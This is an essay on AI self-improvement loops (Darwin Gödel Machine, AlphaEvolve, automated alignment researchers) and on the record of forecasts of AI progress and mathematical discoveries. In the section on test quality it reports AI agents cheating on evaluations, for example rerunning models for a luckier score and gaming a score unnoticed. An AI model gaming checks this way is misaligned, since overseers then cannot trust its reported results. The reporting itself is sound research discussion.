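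A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Although Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists, people do a great deal without proof. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to sailors with scurvy and saw them recover, nearly two centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C. A Gödel machine could run a trial like Lind's if it could first prove that the trial had a high enough expected utility. The proof would require axioms about the world, and nobody knows how to write them for questions such as whether a new tool will help or confuse a language model.

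### Change first, then test

According to *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), practical systems run the new code and look at the results where proofs are unavailable. A well-known example comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system consists of coding agents, each a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The model never changes, so the system can improve only the code around it. It starts with an archive containing a single agent and repeats these steps:

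1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and if it does well enough, it goes on to more.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

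After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included viewing a file a few lines at a time and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. They also helped when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

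Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the loop. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never improved others, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the system kept only its latest working version, a single bad change made later progress harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the winning agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The archive let the system build on such agents, even though nobody could tell at round 4 which ones would have successful descendants.

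The design assumes that an agent that is good at programming tasks is also good at improving itself, which is not always true. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that this machine was 2.38 to 6.86 times faster than the Darwin version, and that its estimates of a line's promise correlated with the measured results at 0.778. Its designers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true promise of every line could do whatever a Gödel machine does. Foresight would therefore be valuable, and a rough forecast of how much each line will improve already helps.

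In the Darwin version, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent how to look for improvements, and the system can't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives the median test scores.

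| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Improvement procedure fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so those scores exaggerate the difference. Still, some of the system's changes to the procedure also helped on a new task. Agents with the lasting memory and record of past scores that it had added were much better at producing graders for olympiad mathematics. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The language model and the tests stayed the same throughout.

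### AlphaEvolve and the computers it runs on

AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve almost any program that a computer can score. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then takes a program from its database and prompts a language model to edit it, including other past attempts in the prompt. It runs the edited program through the evaluator and stores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the edits to mutations and the evaluator to natural selection.

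This loop produced the method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The school method for 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, and in 1969 Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer multiplications that worked for ordinary and complex numbers and could also be applied to blocks. The saving grows with larger matrices, because the method is applied repeatedly. Two 1,024×1,024 matrices can be split into 4×4 arrangements of blocks five times over, so the new method needs only (48/49)⁵, or about 90 per cent, as many multiplications as Strassen's.

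AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by rewriting a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods. It took 15 successive mutations to reach the version that succeeded. The evaluator rounded the program's numbers to whole or half numbers, so a method had to be exactly right. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the terms, without knowing how the program found them. Others could also build on the result. *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) lists a paper from June 2025, a month after the announcement, that uses 48 multiplications without complex numbers.

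Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements went back into the computers and models it depends on. Besides the faster training routine, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources and a simpler circuit for Google's AI chips. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of those chips. The system also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

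This is self-improvement, but the direct gains are small. If each round cut training time by 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds. The time saved for engineers may matter more, because it shortens each round. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called one of the circuits counterintuitive, but the company still built it into its chips. Engineers can trust a design they didn't expect, because they can compare the new circuit's behaviour with the old one's.

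### Agents that do the research

Other systems propose experiments in AI research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant the result was as good as training on the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

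*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

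For all ten failures, the winning method also did better than no treatment on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, the researchers had also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in the field, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. For deception, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. That difference also makes the study useful here, because agents that could try many ideas did better than people who had to choose one in advance.

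The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance at the start made no clear difference when the agents could test a method within an hour or so. The agents mostly tried variations on what people already knew, though. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods followed the same published approach.

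In an early experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved the behaviour of an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the unfinished model's score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 could read the audit results even though it could not have predicted everything the more capable model would do.

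### What a good test is worth

All these systems use a test in place of foresight, so their progress depends on how much the test costs and how often it is wrong. If a proposal has probability p of being a real improvement and costs c to produce and test, finding one improvement costs c/p on average. If one proposal in 1,000 works and each costs a cent, an improvement costs $10. If each test is a $1 million training run, an improvement costs $1 billion, and the company badly needs a way to pick better proposals. Halving c reduces the cost of an improvement as much as doubling p does, so a system can make up for poor foresight with cheap tests.

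The system also needs reliable tests. Suppose a test passes every good change but also lets through 1 per cent of the bad ones. If 1 proposal in 10 is good, 92 per cent of the changes that pass will be good. If only 1 in 1,000 is good, the figure drops to 9 per cent, because the bad changes that pass outnumber the good ones. A system that guesses almost blindly therefore needs a much better test than one that has a fair idea of what will work.

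Mathematics comes closest to having such a test. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It accepts a correct proof whether or not anyone foresaw it and rejects a wrong one however plausible it looks. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but for a famous conjecture that is far easier than finding the proof.

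Elsewhere, much of the difficulty is in writing the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Their first attempts left out requirements they had not realised they had. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, because AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test to score its proposals.

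Agents can also exploit a weak test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became the winning method, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the score and a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice.

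Some errors can pass a system's checks without any cheating. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, though all ten lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 points or more. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten suggests that the methods did some harm. If a system adopted a series of changes like these, the damage might become obvious only after several rounds, when it would be harder to trace.

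### Benthall's limits

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for a different kind of limit on self-improvement. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

Bostrom called this resistance recalcitrance (R). If the effort O grows in proportion to intelligence I while R stays constant, growth is exponential. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) points out that R might also rise, for instance because a system finds the easy improvements first. Suppose I starts at 10 and O = I. If R stays at 10, I reaches about 1,480 after 50 years. If R always equals I, I grows by one unit a year and reaches only 60 in the same period.

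Benthall then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. In his model, which is based on Bayes' rule, a system could improve the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its starting beliefs, or its data. Accuracy can only improve until the calculations are perfect, and hardware limits their speed. The system has no sensible way to improve its starting beliefs without evidence. It can always use more or better data, but it has to get them from the world. Benthall concludes that a system could improve only to a limited extent by rewriting its own algorithms, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

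Benthall's argument concerns the pace of improvement, whereas Popper's concerns the content of new ideas and would apply even to a machine with unlimited data and computing power. Benthall's argument would still apply if the machine had the best possible algorithm, because that algorithm would need chips to run on and data to learn from. It is also a forecast of magnitude, which Popper's argument does not rule out.

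Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and there are good reasons to agree. A ceiling limits growth only when a system gets near it, and he doesn't estimate how far away the ceilings are. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with the same language model by changing only the code around it. Benthall's model also barely accounts for mathematical discovery, since a perfect Bayesian already knows every theorem. A real system can make discoveries by calculating better, and AlphaEvolve needed no new observations of the world to find its 48-multiplication algorithm. Steady growth can also be fast if the yearly gain is large.

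Benthall's argument about data is stronger, because test results are data too. Zhang and colleagues needed about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench, and their tests only involved fixing software. A system that wanted to know whether a drug prevents dementia would have to wait years for each answer, however good its proposals were. Where tests are slow, self-improvement will be slow for the reason he gives, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the ideas.

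### Slower, or riskier?

Popper's limit does not in itself slow self-improvement. People have made discoveries without foreseeing them in full, and a machine could not speed up its own discoveries that way, because foreseeing a discovery in full would mean having already made it. Partial foresight, such as a good sense of which experiments are promising, does save time, and Popper's argument doesn't rule it out. How much a system needs it depends on the time and resources each test takes.

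The argument implies that self-improvement is riskier in one respect, because tests are ideas too. Engineers can state today that they want a faster program or a higher score, and those tests will still work when the improvement comes from an idea they didn't expect. But they can't write a test for a failure nobody has thought of, such as one that appears only when Wren's successor runs as a thousand copies. Chen and colleagues list this among the dangers of letting AI train AI. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works on its own for days, so each test takes much longer than a test of programming speed. Capability could then improve faster than safety, even though both advance by trial and error.

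How much this unpredictability matters depends partly on how quickly a system adopts what it finds. Once a new design exists, engineers can study it before they use it, as Google's did with the circuit, but they lose that protection if changes arrive faster than they can read them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is another safeguard. It records which earlier agent each new one came from, so if a fault shows up in round 60, researchers can trace it to the change that caused it and go back to an earlier version. Doing so doesn't undo whatever the faulty version has already done outside the laboratory.

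## How well have discoveries and AI capability gains been forecast?

Engineers can prepare for a discovery they can't describe if they know roughly how large its effects will be or when it will come. People have made both kinds of forecast about AI for years, and by late 2026 many could be checked. The most accurate were forecasts of a language model's average error, made before its training had finished. Some of the least accurate put AI's first solution of a famous mathematical problem decades too late. Few people have tried to forecast the content of a discovery, and the closest tests only require choosing between two written answers.

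### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that p was typically e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

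L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. With roughly the same amount of computation, DeepMind could have trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a lower loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every task they tested. On a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, compared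 with 60 per cent for Gopher.

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph, fitted the formula again, and got 1.82 for the first term instead of 1.69. The predicted losses from the two versions differ by about 0.04 for Chinchilla itself, but by 0.13 for a model with unlimited size and data. Like most fitted curves, the law is much more reliable near the data than far beyond it.

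OpenAI used a similar law for its GPT-4 model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4 would. They made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it.

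OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The published graph shows a good match for one group. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. These were forecasts of magnitude, made before anyone could know the answer. But OpenAI published them only along with the results and left out the amounts of computation, so outsiders couldn't check them or see how many other forecasts it had tried.

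### From average error to particular abilities

Companies usually care less about the loss itself than about whether the next model will be able to fix a bug or plan an experiment, which the loss predicts poorly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with up to 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have expected the largest to be bad at arithmetic.

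Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a right answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A forecaster who tracked single digits would have seen the improvement coming. This helps anyone who can choose the measure, but someone who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a sudden improvement.

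Average scores across many tasks have been easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much computation. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a collection of difficult tasks and 18 for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss. A simple law fitted well in only 39 per cent of cases. In the others, the scores jumped, got worse with scale, or followed no clear pattern.

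The GPT-4 report includes a reversal of this kind. In one task, a person makes a sensible bet and loses, and the model has to say whether the bet was a good decision. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, follows a broader measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, however long the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

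p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model's horizon is a limited guide to whether it can do a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved about another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

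When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023.

A forecaster who extended the original trend for a year would have expected about 2 hours 45 minutes in early 2026, or just under six hours if she had assumed one doubling every 131 days. In February 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth remained exponential, as she would have predicted, but her forecast would have been too low by a factor of two to four. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that figures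 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Reporting on it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

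Two checks published that autumn help to show how reliable the trend is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The choice of tasks may explain some of the fast growth while models' horizons were in that easier range. But growth didn't slow as models went well past 30 minutes, so this can't explain the whole trend.

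*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times. METR leaves out failed attempts, for example, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. At one doubling every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

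A more damaging objection is that the trend may be a poor guide to anything outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons inferred from METR's chart and a general index of AI ability with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were over 100, and the gap was growing. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work depends on colleagues, old code and goals that nobody has written down. METR warns that its horizons don't carry over to whole jobs. So even if a forecast of the test score is right, a forecast of the effect on research made from the same curve can be wrong by a factor of 30. Popper's warning that trends can stop doesn't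 cover this problem, because here the trend continues but people misread what it measures.

### Forecasters' scorecards

Many forecasters combine several trend curves with their own judgment. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. She also suspected that the measure would stop making sense at that length, because people usually split a project of several weeks into smaller pieces.

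*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of forecasts with results. It covers 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and what had happened by October 2026. In August 2025, as a member of a forecasting panel, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He did not expect a score of 97 per cent until 2030. AI scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

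Forecasts from an earlier survey were much more accurate on the same test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared these one-year forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The table compares these forecasts with some of the later ones.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
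| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The survey's forecasters had the advantage of a shorter period to cover. But they also judged the speed of progress better, since Todd's figure for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't grasped that these scores tend to grow exponentially at first, so going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

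Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, made some of the least accurate forecasts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The scenario in *AI 2027* was unusually accurate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. But *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

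These misses are weaker evidence that people underestimate AI than they seem, because they aren't independent. Mathematics scores, task lengths and revenue all rose partly because the same models improved, so one mistake about the speed of progress would produce most of the errors. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

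The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record with less obvious bias. It graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. The hit rate is a poor measure of skill, though, because the predictions didn't include probabilities. Someone who gets half of their bold predictions right may be a better forecaster than someone who gets 90 per cent of their safe ones right.

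The panel that Todd joined is the largest regular one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports what its members expected that April and May. METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the measured horizon had already made most of the increase that both groups expected over eight months.

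The same experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so AI would get there early in 2027 if each doubling took seven months. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. They may have had good reasons, but this record suggests that forecasters have been too quick to expect slowdowns.

The panel also forecast AGI, though nobody can score those forecasts yet. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Half of the experts' 80 per cent falls by their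 median year, which implies only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. This is easy to miss when people quote the year alone.

### When would famous problems fall?

Long before AI, mathematicians were bad at predicting when discoveries would be made. According to Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970), David Hilbert said in a lecture in Göttingen around 1920 that he expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But he thought nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That was proved about ten years later. Fermat's last theorem took until the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis until 2026, the reverse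 of the order he expected.

Early AI researchers expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The example people usually give of such a proof is from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s.

Forecasts can also be based on how long problems have stayed open, rather than on opinions. Hisano and Sornette (2012) did this in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, and their data were roughly consistent with each open conjecture having a 1 per cent chance of being solved in any given year. They also warned that the number of mathematicians had grown so much that the past rate might be of little use for forecasting.

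An assumed rate of 1 per cent a year for solving open problems was a poor guide in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known and important open problem, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). At 1 per cent a year, we should expect about seven of any 722 open problems to be solved in a year. OpenAI chose which results to release, so this isn't a fair sample, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

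In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids always have smooth solutions. Forecasters who thought specifically about AI also missed this. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd had given such an event a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt came much closer in July 2025, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

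In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Even after the autumn's events, people didn't expect the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and announced the proof on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the expected date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was still in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz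 notes that many people there don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it said 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Hisano and Sornette's crude rate of 1 per cent a year gives about 0.11 per cent. Taking the Metaculus date as a median and spreading the chance evenly gives about 0.8 per cent. Claude's forecast was lower than both, and the Metaculus figure was above the limit Claude considered reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's main mistake was overlooking that people are more likely to ask such a question when something has already happened.

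A forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens much earlier than its median date. A forecaster whose median is nine years away, and who assumes a constant chance each year, gives the event about a 7 per cent chance in the first year. With a median of 2054, she would give it about a 5 per cent chance in the first two years. One early arrival is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast, but several in a row suggest that the forecasters misjudged the rate.

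The forecasts we can already check are also a biased sample. In 2026 we can see that a forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis was too late. If a problem forecast for 2035 will really take until 2080, we won't find out for another nine years. Every recent forecast that we can already score long before its date was too pessimistic, so a scorecard made now exaggerates how often people are too pessimistic.

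Mowshowitz thinks some people then overcorrected. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is roughly the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the probability on a betting market that it would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50. The market probability of a verified solution within 37 days was 16 per cent, which Mowshowitz considers too high, though he thinks the earlier price was too low.

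### Guessing results before seeing them

Content forecasts sometimes succeed. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight close to 70. He measured its density as 4.7, but Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a better measurement gave 5.9. The forecast worked because Mendeleev already had the theory that determined the element's place in the table. Historians give him part of the credit for the discovery, as the argument about the wheel would lead us to expect.

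There are too few forecasts like that for a controlled test, so researchers have instead tested whether people and models can recognise a result they haven't seen. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built a test called BrainBench for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a changed result. For example, the original might report that activity in a brain region rose, and the altered version that it fell. The task was to pick the real abstract. A language model calculated which version was less surprising as text and chose that one.

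The models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscience experts. Counting only answers from people who rated their own expertise on the topic highest raised the experts' average to just 66.2 per cent. The models didn't seem to have memorised the abstracts. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the background and methods.

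This is impressive, but it isn't quite a forecast, because scientists write the background section of an abstract after they know the result and choose what to mention accordingly. A model could pick up that slant without knowing what the experiment would show, but someone planning the experiment wouldn't have that clue.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested forecasts closer to the decision a research team has to make. They gave language models descriptions of two ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of tests. The 1,585 pairs came from papers published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose frontier model, did no better than chance, even when it could look up earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that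 the researchers had trained on 6,000 other pairs chose correctly 77 per cent of the time.

On pairs of ideas about language processing, the system scored 64.4 per cent and a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9. If there were 45 pairs, as the percentages suggest, the system got 29 right and the experts 22. That is too few pairs to measure the gap precisely, but the experts' score was no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had proposed, the system scored 63.6 per cent, 13 points below the headline figure. This lower score is probably the best guide to the system's value on new research.

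Models have done less well on the newest of these tests. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had experts label the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for a human. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

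With only 92 pairs, small differences in score could easily be due to luck. Random guessing would score below 45 per cent about one time in six, and the 95 per cent margin of error around the best model's 60 per cent reaches almost down to chance. Even so, the rerun gives no sign that newer models are catching up with people on this task, although they have improved greatly at mathematics.

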